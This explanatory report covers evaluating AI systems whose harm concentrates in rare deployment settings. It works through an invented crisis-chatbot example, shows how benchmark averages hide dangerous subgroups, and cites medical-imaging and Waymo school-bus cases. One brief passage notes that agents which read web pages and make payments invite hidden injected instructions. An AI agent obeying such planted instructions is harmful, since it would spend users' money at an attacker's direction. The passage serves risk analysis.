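# Evaluating AI systems whose risk is concentrated in particular deployment settings

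## What does it mean for an AI system's risk to be concentrated in one setting?

An AI system's risk is concentrated when one setting accounts for a far larger share of its expected harm than of its use. The question arises mainly with general-purpose systems. The same chatbot may draft a letter for one person, summarise a contract for another and talk to someone who is thinking of suicide. It probably won't be equally reliable in all three conversations, and the harm a mistake could do will probably differ too.

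Developers and outside evaluators test such systems largely with benchmarks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, defines a benchmark as a standardised test or metric for comparing AI systems "on a fixed set of tasks". An average-case benchmark averages the results into one score. An error rate of 2% on such a test means that the system got 2% of the tasks in the set wrong, with each task counted once. It doesn't measure how often people bring tasks like these to the system or how much a wrong answer harms them, so evaluators have to investigate both separately.

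### Settings, shares and rates

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a November 2025 report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define a system's deployment context as its intended use case combined with the specific environment in which it runs. They illustrate the point with a military that has two AI systems. One only scans and transliterates archival documents, while the other works inside a targeting system. The environment is the same for both, yet only the targeting system is in what the authors call a high-stakes context. "Deployment setting", or simply "setting", means the same combination of use and environment. (The vocabulary is not settled: Bengio and colleagues call the whole combination the "deployment environment", a term that in the Apollo report covers only half of it.)

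A setting's exposure share is the fraction of all use that takes place in it. Software engineers have long worked with a full list of these shares, which they call an operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) defines it as a set of probabilities, one for each non-overlapping kind of demand, so the shares add up to one and no conversation counts twice. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) shows how much a model's reliability depends on these shares. He cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. For a user whose questions resemble the easier test 90% of the time and the harder one 10% of the time, the model would be right about 87% of the time. If those proportions were reversed, the same model would be right about 59% of the time.

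The failure rate is the fraction of uses in a setting that end in the failure under study. It depends on what counts as one use, since settling a billing dispute, Zhao's example, may take several exchanges. It also depends on who or what decides that a failure has occurred. The choice of event matters too because, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, the same system may have a tiny chance of doing harm in a given interaction and still be almost certain to do harm at least once during a year.

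Finally, severity is the harm that one failure does in a given setting, relative to a failure in ordinary use. It is the quantity evaluators most often leave out. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, 14 of which gave a principled reason for the levels they chose.

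### The harm formula and an invented example

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces that wording to an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act has nearly the same words. Neither definition settles how to combine the two. The simplest answer is to multiply them and add up the products, which gives an expected value. Applied to settings:

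expected harm per use = sum over all settings of (exposure share × failure rate × severity)

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations. Of these, 990,000 are ordinary, and a failure might be a wrong date or a mistake in a recipe. The other 10,000 are with people in crisis, and a failure might be a reply that misses a threat of suicide.

| | Ordinary use | People in crisis | All use |
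|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Exposure share | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 5% | 0.149% |
| Failures | 990 | 500 | 1,490 |
| Severity of one failure | 1 | 100 | |
| Harm (failures × severity) | 990 | 50,000 | 50,990 |
| Share of failures | 66% | 34% | 100% |
| Share of harm | 2% | 98% | 100% |

The average failure rate, 0.149%, is close to the rate for ordinary use because nearly all conversations are ordinary use. The crisis setting accounts for 1% of the conversations, 34% of the failures and 98% of the harm. A setting's share of the harm exceeds its share of the use whenever its failure rate times the severity of its failures is above the average for all use. In the crisis setting this product is 5, which is 98 times the average of about 0.051.

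The crisis setting accounts for more than half of the harm at any severity above about 2, far below the invented value of 100. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which proposes separate failure limits for different uses of one model, weights failures from 0.5 (low) to 3 (critical), a sixfold range. If a crisis failure were six times as bad as an ordinary one, the crisis setting would account for 75% of the harm.

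The exposure share is just as open to challenge. Yu and colleagues put self-harm at about 0.05% of queries in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Self-harm is a narrower category than "people in crisis", but if the crisis share were that small, the setting would produce 25 failures in a million conversations and still account for 71% of the harm. The average failure rate would fall to 0.102%, barely distinguishable from the rate for ordinary use.

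Yu and colleagues also did this type of calculation for current models, using the case of American teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the threshold for a good answer 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. They also assumed the frequency of use, and they present the result as an illustration rather than a count of injured people. It still shows why a failure rate alone is not enough to rank two systems by the harm they may do.

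The formula above is limited because its severity term combines the chance that a failure leads to harm with the average severity of that harm. A severity of 100 could mean that every crisis failure does 100 units of harm, or that one in ten does 1,000 and the rest do none. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating deployed systems that nobody has yet validated empirically, separates the two because a failure does not always cause harm. For example, a nurse may catch a wrong dose. The framework multiplies the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm after the safeguards have acted, and the average severity of that harm.

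Srivastava adds that severity must be measured on a ratio scale, where 100 is a hundred times as severe as 1, before it can be multiplied. A grade from 1 to 5 does not meet this requirement, and Gasiola and colleagues doubt that money, the usual common unit, suits harms to free expression or democracy. The formula also leaves out harm that arises without any failure, as when a system does exactly what its owner intended and hurts someone.

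### Frequent failure, severe failure and spillover

In the running example, failures in the crisis setting are 50 times as frequent and 100 times as severe as elsewhere. Either difference alone can concentrate risk in one setting.

Even if a crisis failure did no more harm than an ordinary one, the crisis setting would still account for 34% of the harm with 1% of the use, because failures are more frequent there. Failures also cluster in medical questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on a fixed set of clinical questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error. A question is not a setting, but a clinic whose patients mostly have problems like those 15 would see a much higher failure rate than the test average suggests.

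Risk can also be concentrated in one setting because failures there are more severe, even if they are no more frequent. An assistant that recommends the wrong drug on a screen gives a doctor the chance to notice, but an agent with authority to place the order may not. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes this general point about recommendations that a system may act on rather than only display, and argues that a scheduling assistant and a clinical agent need different safeguards. Stix and colleagues, who count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself among high-stakes contexts, say that the chance of a malfunction there is "not necessarily higher". These contexts stand out because of the consequences of a malfunction. If the crisis setting had the ordinary failure rate of 0.1%, it would have 10 failures in 10,000 conversations, but those 10 would do slightly more harm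 than the 990 failures everywhere else.

A setting can be high-stakes without concentrating risk. If careful engineering had brought the crisis failure rate down to 0.001%, the setting would account for 1% of the use and 1% of the harm. It would still be high-stakes, because each failure would be as severe as before.

Spillover is harm that starts in one setting and reaches people or systems outside it. For example, an agent in a bank's back office might write a wrong value into a customer database that sixty other programs read. The conversation in which the error occurred may look trivial. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats spillover as a separate factor, "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or money that an action can reach, and multiplies it by probability and severity. Stix and colleagues likewise ask evaluators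 to look for failures that cascade through connected systems, whether or not the other systems use AI.

An evaluator can also leave the formula unchanged and count the outside harm as part of severity, provided nobody counts it again where it occurs. If the bank's error causes 1 unit of harm at the desk and 1 unit in each of the sixty programs, its severity is 61, but an evaluator who reads only the transcript will record 1. The comparison with nursing homes and jails in epidemic models also starts from spillover.

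### Four problems that look similar

A rare failure may not be tied to any particular setting, since the faults that cause rare failures can be spread evenly across everything the software does. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years on average. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

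The crisis failures in the running example are the opposite case, because the setting is rare but failures within it are not. At a failure rate of 5%, an evaluator who tried twenty crisis conversations would expect to see one failure. The two problems overlap when a failure is rare even within its setting. Suppose the 10,000 crisis conversations produced one failure instead of 500, with a severity of 50,000. The expected harm would be the same, but twenty test conversations would almost certainly contain no failures. Some people would also consider a small chance of disaster worse than its expected value suggests, an objection that Gasiola and colleagues raise against relying on expected risk alone.

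When real use differs from the test, old evidence may no longer hold. Risk can be concentrated even when the two match perfectly, as long as some settings are much worse than others. But a change between test and use may affect one setting in particular. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that language models stayed properly cautious about cause and effect in 91.7% to 100% of cases when researchers framed the question academically, but that this caution declined sharply when the same models gave practical advice. The academic test would largely miss a failure that affects people seeking advice. The mix of use can also change. If the invented chatbot became known as a good listener and the crisis share of its use rose from 1% to 3%, total harm would roughly triple, even though the failure rate within each setting stayed the same.

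In a deliberate attack, somebody is trying to make the system fail. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunctions, and Zhao treats security as a separate argument from reliability. The distinction is needed because the exposure share in the formula describes how often a situation arises, and an attacker can make it arise at will. By contrast, a chatbot may fail a person in crisis even though she is not attacking it.

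Attackers have reason to seek out settings where they can profit from a failure, so their attacks can concentrate risk there. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and can make payments is an obvious target for instructions hidden in a page. Even if the agent had made a million harmless purchases, an evaluator could infer little from them about how it would respond to a page containing such instructions.

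Unequal performance across groups concerns who is harmed by a system's failures. *AI Harmonics* (2025) measures that kind of concentration by applying a Lorenz curve, the graph economists use to show how unevenly income is spread, to recorded AI incidents and the groups of people they harmed. Harm can be concentrated in one setting without being concentrated in one group, because the same person may use a system in different settings. A man may ask for a recipe at noon and be in crisis at midnight, so a breakdown of failures by age and sex could look even while nearly all the harm came from midnight conversations.

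When a setting has mostly one group of users, it is hard to tell whether a risk comes from the group or the use. For example, the test by Yu and colleagues combines a group, teenagers, with a use, asking a chatbot for help after a suicide attempt. If a model did badly on this test, an evaluator would need to try the same scenarios with adult users, and ordinary questions with teenage users, to learn whether the problem came from the user's age, the subject or the combination.

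## Why can a good average score hide a dangerous setting?

Evaluators could calculate the expected harm directly if they knew the exposure share, failure rate and severity for every setting. They rarely know all three, so they rely on the average score from a sample of test tasks. That score can look good even when one setting accounts for most of the harm. The test may weight settings differently from real use or contain too few cases from a rare setting. It may also put a dangerous subgroup in the same category as a harmless one, or measure something other than the failure that matters.

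### Weights that differ from real use

An average score is a weighted sum. In real use, the weight of each setting is its exposure share. On a benchmark, the weight is the share of test tasks that come from that setting, which depends on what the benchmark's designers chose to include. If a system performs the same way within each setting on the test as in use, then:

real-use loss = sum over all settings of (exposure share × loss)

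benchmark loss = sum over all settings of (benchmark share × loss)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the error that comes from the weights alone:

real-use loss − benchmark loss = sum over all settings of (exposure share − benchmark share) × loss

"Loss" can mean either the failure rate in a setting or the harm per use, which is the failure rate times severity. Both sets of shares add up to one, so the differences in brackets add up to zero. The total is positive when the settings that make up a larger share of real use than of the benchmark have, on balance, higher losses.

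Suppose a benchmark for the chatbot in the running example contains only ordinary conversations. The chatbot fails in 0.1% of them, only 0.049 percentage points below its real average of 0.149%. But the real harm per conversation is about 0.051 units, 51 times the 0.001 units estimated from the benchmark.

A benchmark can also overstate the average failure rate. If half the test conversations were with people in crisis, the measured failure rate would be 2.55%, about 17 times the real average. The test might still be useful, as long as nobody used that figure to predict the failure rate in ordinary use.

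*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models this gap for organisations that choose AI systems by their benchmark scores. "Jagged" refers to how AI performance varies across tasks. Gans concludes that a benchmark understates an organisation's losses if and only if the system does worst on the tasks the organisation uses it for most. To match the equation above, "most" has to mean "more than in the benchmark". In the running example, crisis conversations are the rarest use, but a benchmark that omits them still understates the losses.

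Gans recommends that providers report performance by task category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. A counselling charity that expected 30% of its conversations to be with people in crisis could then work out that the chatbot would fail 1.57% of the time, more than ten times the average for all users.

In a theoretical paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues that users may meet a system's weak spots more often than a count of those weak spots suggests. He imagines a bridge whose supports represent tasks the model has learned to do, with errors that grow with the distance between supports. The spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, so the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Someone whose limit was 6 metres would wrongly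 accept the bridge based on the 5-metre average. Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones.

When Gans places the supports at random, the gap containing a user's task is on average twice as wide as the average gap, because he assumes that tasks are spread evenly and so wide gaps contain more of them. He presents no data on whether real tasks are spread this way, and people may learn to avoid the tasks a system does badly. In the model, users who can see the supports cross the narrow gaps and avoid the wide ones, but a person in crisis may be less able to judge when to stop relying on a chatbot.

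### Too few cases from a rare setting

Correct weights don't solve the problem if the sample is small. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts in proportion to real use. About ten will come from people in crisis. The chance that any one prompt is both a crisis prompt and a failure is 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, so the chance of seeing no crisis failure in the whole test is:

(1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

There is a 61% chance that the test records no crisis failures, even though the crisis setting is responsible for 98% of the harm, and a 30% chance that it records exactly one. A single crisis failure would raise the measured failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, as much as a mistake in a recipe would, and the evaluator would have to read the transcript to notice the difference.

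A test is even more likely to miss crisis failures if the setting is rarer. Yu and colleagues put the share of self-harm queries in WildChat at 0.05%. At that share, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 61% chance of including no crisis conversations and about a 98% chance of including no crisis failures. In the original example, a sample of 10,000 prompts would very likely include at least one crisis failure, but about 8,900 of the 9,000 extra prompts would be ordinary ones. Testing the crisis setting with its own sample takes far fewer prompts.

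### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Reporting results by category, as Gans recommends, helps only if the categories separate the dangerous cases from the rest. Categories in medical data can fail to do this. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used "hidden stratification" to describe data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases which affect model performance and patient outcomes. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan.

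Their most worrying case concerned pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The researchers examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether the patient had a drain.

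They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without them. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, the overall result mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. Untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening, while treated pneumothorax is usually benign, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. A hospital using the network to find new cases would see few patients with drains, so the test set also gave those patients too much weight.

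A model can also do badly on a small subgroup without any such shortcut. In a test of hip-fracture detection, a network found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. Larger subgroups can have the same problem. In a set of limb X-rays, the AUC for telling abnormal from normal images was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, the most common of the three abnormalities the researchers examined. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap would matter little in practice because degenerative joint disease is rarely urgent. Judging how much harm a subgroup's high failure rate would do takes medical knowledge.

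*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, a later guidance paper, advises developers to test relevant subsets separately, for example by type of scanner or patient group, and to keep the metadata needed to identify them. But hidden failures often do not match the information developers have, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical images with missing records. One reason, given in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), is that performance can drop because of features of the image signal that clinical records leave out. Breaking results down by age, sex or hospital will not find those features.

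Automated searches have had mixed results. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. The same method did not clearly separate the subgroups in the limb X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that all such methods face a difficulty because training makes a network ignore variation irrelevant to its task. An evaluator may need that variation to find the failures.

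These studies are about medical images, but a chatbot developer could make the same mistake. Suppose a report had a category called "emotional support", in which 90% of the conversations were about stress at work or a break-up and 10% were with people in crisis. At the failure rates in the running example, the category's overall failure rate would be 0.59%. A reader could not tell from that figure that the rate was 0.1% for the conversations about stress or a break-up and 5% for those with people in crisis.

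### A test that measures something else

Better weights, more prompts and finer categories do not help if the test measures the wrong behaviour. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common tests for gender bias predict bias in the kind of writing people ask language models to do. The paper called these "trick tests", because researchers design them to provoke a biased answer rather than to resemble normal use.

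Lum and colleagues adapted three such tests. In two of them, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared how likely male and female words were to come next. One of these tests measured how far the model was from treating male and female words equally, and the other measured whether it favoured male words overall. The third test used 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two workers, such as a physician and a secretary. It measured whether the model identified the right person more reliably when the answer fitted a gender stereotype.

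The researchers then gave the models three writing tasks: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a particular job, a short profile of an imaginary user of a product, and a simple paragraph for someone learning English. They used 40 occupations and generated 30 or 64 texts for each occupation and task, depending on the model. They counted the pronouns in each text to calculate the same three measures of bias as in the abstract tests.

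They tested seven models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, and found no correspondence between results on the abstract tests and results on the writing tasks. Among the Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on all three abstract tests. On the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three measures on each of three tasks). Picking one of the three models at random each time would identify the least biased one in three comparisons on average.

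Results also differed between the writing tasks. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories did not necessarily write balanced user profiles, so even a realistic test of one setting may be a poor predictor of behavior in another.

The comparison above involves only three models, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The study covers one kind of bias, treats gender as binary, and uses prompts that the researchers wrote rather than a systematic sample of real ones. Lum and colleagues also did not measure whether the texts affected readers. Their result is a good reason to check whether an abstract test predicts behaviour in a given setting, but it does not establish that such tests fail for current models or for other kinds of harm.

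A classifier can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used collection of real and fake news. It treats each article as a combination of content that bears on whether the story is true and a "provenance signature", the publisher's style and formatting. If most of the fake articles came from a few publishers, a classifier could score well by recognising their style. It might then fail on a false story from a publisher with a different style, and testing it on more articles from the same collection might not reveal the problem.

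### A better average with more harm

An average can also improve while the system becomes more dangerous. Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the running example trains a new model. Its failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05% in ordinary conversations but rises from 5% to 7% with people in crisis. The mix of use stays the same.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in ordinary use | 0.1% | 0.05% |
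| Failure rate with people in crisis | 5% | 7% |
| Average failure rate | 0.149% | 0.12% |
| Failures in ordinary use | 990 | 495 |
| Failures with people in crisis | 500 | 700 |
| All failures | 1,490 | 1,195 |
| Harm (failures × severity) | 50,990 | 70,495 |

The average failure rate falls by about a fifth, but the harm rises by 38%. A test of 1,000 prompts drawn in proportion to use would probably not reveal the problem, because the expected number of crisis failures would rise only from 0.5 to 0.7.

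The new model prevents 495 ordinary failures and adds 200 crisis failures, so it does more harm if a crisis failure is more than about 2.5 times as bad as an ordinary one. The conclusion is more sensitive to the exposure share. If only 0.05% of conversations were with people in crisis, the new model would prevent about 500 ordinary failures and add 10 crisis failures, so it would do more harm only if a crisis failure were more than about 50 times as bad.

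### When an average is a good guide

Averages have advantages. One fixed test is cheaper to run than a separate test for every setting. An average over many tasks varies less by chance than a result from a handful, and people can use it to compare systems that have all done the same tasks.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, illustrates the value of giving every system the same tests, using simulations where the true ranking is known. When every simulated language model took every task, simple averages ranked the models correctly. When simulated security products took only 67% of the tests, and some tests were much harder than others, the rank correlation between the averages and the true order was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Products that had mostly faced easy attacks looked better than they were.

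But Kang's simulations assume that each system has a single underlying ability, so that a better system is more likely to succeed at every task. They could not produce a system like the new chatbot in the table above. Whether averages are a safe guide therefore depends on how often real systems improve in one setting and get worse in another.

Scores on different tests often rise and fall together. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports high correlations between the rankings that most mathematics benchmarks produce. Even AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, had rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of about 0.62 to 0.71 with the others. If there are no ties, this means that AIME 2024 and another benchmark put a pair of models in the same order roughly 81% to 86% of the time. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses this kind of regularity in BenchPress, a method for predicting a model's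 score on one benchmark from other benchmark results.

However, even when benchmarks rank two models in the same order, an evaluator can't tell from the ranking how often either one fails. If every chatbot failed 50 times as often with people in crisis as in ordinary use, the average score would still rank the chatbots correctly but would not reveal the danger. Mathematics benchmarks are also more similar to one another than a mathematics problem is to a conversation about suicide.

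The strongest evidence for relying on averages comes from tests on unfamiliar data. Models that do better on data like their training data usually do better on data from elsewhere too, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically when this pattern should break down. That depends on spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that help a model get the right answer but are unrelated to what it is supposed to recognise.

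Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a plain account of that work, gives the example of a model trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The model may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. It will keep its high score if new pictures also show cows on grass, but the shortcut will cause errors if they show camels on grass. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen et al. say that a shortcut causes such errors only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much weaker in the new data. The chest drain shortcut meets this condition because a patient with an undiagnosed collapsed lung has no drain.

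Salaudeen and colleagues checked the leading datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They concluded that these datasets lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test for. If so, the pattern looks more dependable than it is because researchers have mostly tested it on data where shortcuts still work.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) offers some independent support. It compares methods for predicting a model's performance on new data and finds that they fail when subgroups involve strong spurious correlations. The methods work reasonably well on ordinary image categories without that problem, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

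Pooling can also hide failures within a single dataset. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset and recorded which examples each model got right. They then searched for large subsets on which models that scored better on familiar data did worse, and checked the result with models left out of the search.

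In one study of chest X-rays, researchers trained models on four collections of images and tested them on a fifth. Models that were more accurate on images like those they were trained on also tended to be more accurate on the fifth collection as a whole (correlation 0.86). But on a subset containing 77% of that collection, they tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.60). Their overall accuracy was still higher because they gained so much on the remaining 23%. A hospital that chose a model by its average accuracy could have ended up with one that did worse on most of its patients.

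The researchers' checks make it less likely that they found a subset with a negative correlation only because they searched a large dataset for one. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the subset they found was not simply a collection of hard cases. The result also held, though more weakly, when the models used for the search and those used for the check had different architectures.

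This pattern appeared in about half of a collection of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, but in only 6% of a collection of drawings and photographs. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in MIT EECS's news article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The measurements support a weaker claim. To count, a subset needed a correlation of −0.3 or below, which means that models that were better on average tended to do worse on it, but the best of them was not necessarily the worst.

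It is also unclear how far the finding applies to general-purpose systems. Most of the models were image classifiers trained for one task, and the language models ranged from BERT to GPT-2, which dates from 2019. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them for the task, the negative correlations disappeared, and the correlation on the chest X-ray subset was 0.94. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence that such models avoid shortcuts, because the models may have seen all of the images during their original training, or none of them. In either case, the test would not compare familiar data with unfamiliar data.

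## Where have AI failures been found to cluster?

Unlike the invented chatbot, real systems don't come with a known exposure share, failure rate and severity for each setting. Regulators, researchers and developers have nonetheless documented failures in particular settings for driverless cars, chatbots, hospital software and AI agents. To show that a setting has a higher failure rate, they need to count uses as well as failures there, then compare the resulting rate with the rate of the same failure elsewhere. Most of the available evidence lacks at least one of these numbers.

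### Driverless cars and school buses

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Its cars had 0.67, or 82% fewer, and they had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work.

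Waymo's injury crashes cluster in rear-end collisions, which make up about half of them, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. But Waymo still had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than the human estimate. Their share is large because other types of crash fell further, with injury crashes between vehicles at intersections down 96%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also compares shares, using the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. Its method works without mileage data, so it cannot measure whether any type of crash has become more or less frequent per mile.

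Crash counts can miss failures around school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, since children may be crossing the road. A car that drives past without hitting anyone has broken the law and put children at risk, but it doesn't add to the crash count. Waymo's crash record could therefore stay excellent no matter how often its cars did this.

The problem became public after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Atlanta in September 2025. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation the following month. By then, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

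Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. When a car had stopped for a bus, the software could now treat the car as blocking the bus and drive it out of the way. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating an increase in the rate of such events. The company installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

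Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported that the school district had counted 24 violations by the middle of January 2026, including four after early December. In December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed the test.

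At least one of these failures had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the driving software alone could have missed this failure, since the software had stopped correctly and a person gave the wrong answer.

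In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

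The problem continued after the correction, but these later incidents don't show that it got worse. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the correction could be several times as long, and the fleet's mileage may also have changed. Outsiders can't work out the rate from NHTSA's count because the agency marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing.

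*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, which is the closest available figure to a denominator for a failure rate. Suppose this means 3,000 a week, or 60,000 over twenty school weeks. Dividing Austin's 24 violations by this national total gives a failure rate of 0.04%, which is too low because it leaves out violations in other cities. Austin accounts for about 8% of Waymo's driverless miles. If it also had 8% of the bus encounters, its failure rate would be 0.5%. It is also unclear whether an "encounter" includes driving past a bus that has not stopped.

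Comparing Waymo with human drivers is also difficult. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, so Waymo's 24 were about one in 300. That would be a poor result if Waymo's cars made up one in 1,000 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but a good one if they made up one in 100. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. The district's police pointed out that about 98% of people who received one violation did not receive a second. But a person drives one car, while Waymo's software drives a whole fleet and has far more opportunities to repeat a mistake. Still, a fine may change how a person drives, whereas Waymo's cars will keep making the same error until engineers find the cause.

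Austin's counts are also unusually complete. The district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, and staff review the footage. A city without such cameras would record fewer violations even if Waymo's cars behaved no better there.

Waymo found that, for a time after a software update, its cars passed stopped buses more often. Nobody has published figures showing whether Waymo's cars break the law more often around buses than elsewhere, or more often than human drivers do. The case for treating the setting as high-stakes rests on the harm a collision would cause. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the road.

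Waymo has dealt with two other settings by avoiding them. In 2026 it recalled software that could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads, and according to NHTSA it tightened its weather restrictions until a full remedy was ready. NHTSA also reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones. Both measures reduce the exposure share without changing the failure rate. Austin's school district had asked for a similar measure, keeping Waymo's cars off the road when school buses run, but Waymo disagreed.

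### Incident reports without a count of uses

Most AI systems have nothing like Waymo's mileage data, so evidence about their failures often comes from collections of news reports. One of the largest, the AI Incident Database, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a collection cannot measure risk on its own, because reports can rise when a system fails more often per use, when people use it more, or when people become more likely to notice and report failures.

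Abraham and colleagues examined how much this matters using driverless cars in California, where companies testing them must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. They compared these mandatory reports with driverless-car incidents in the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together. Allowing for a delay of up to six months in news coverage raised the correlation to no more than 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

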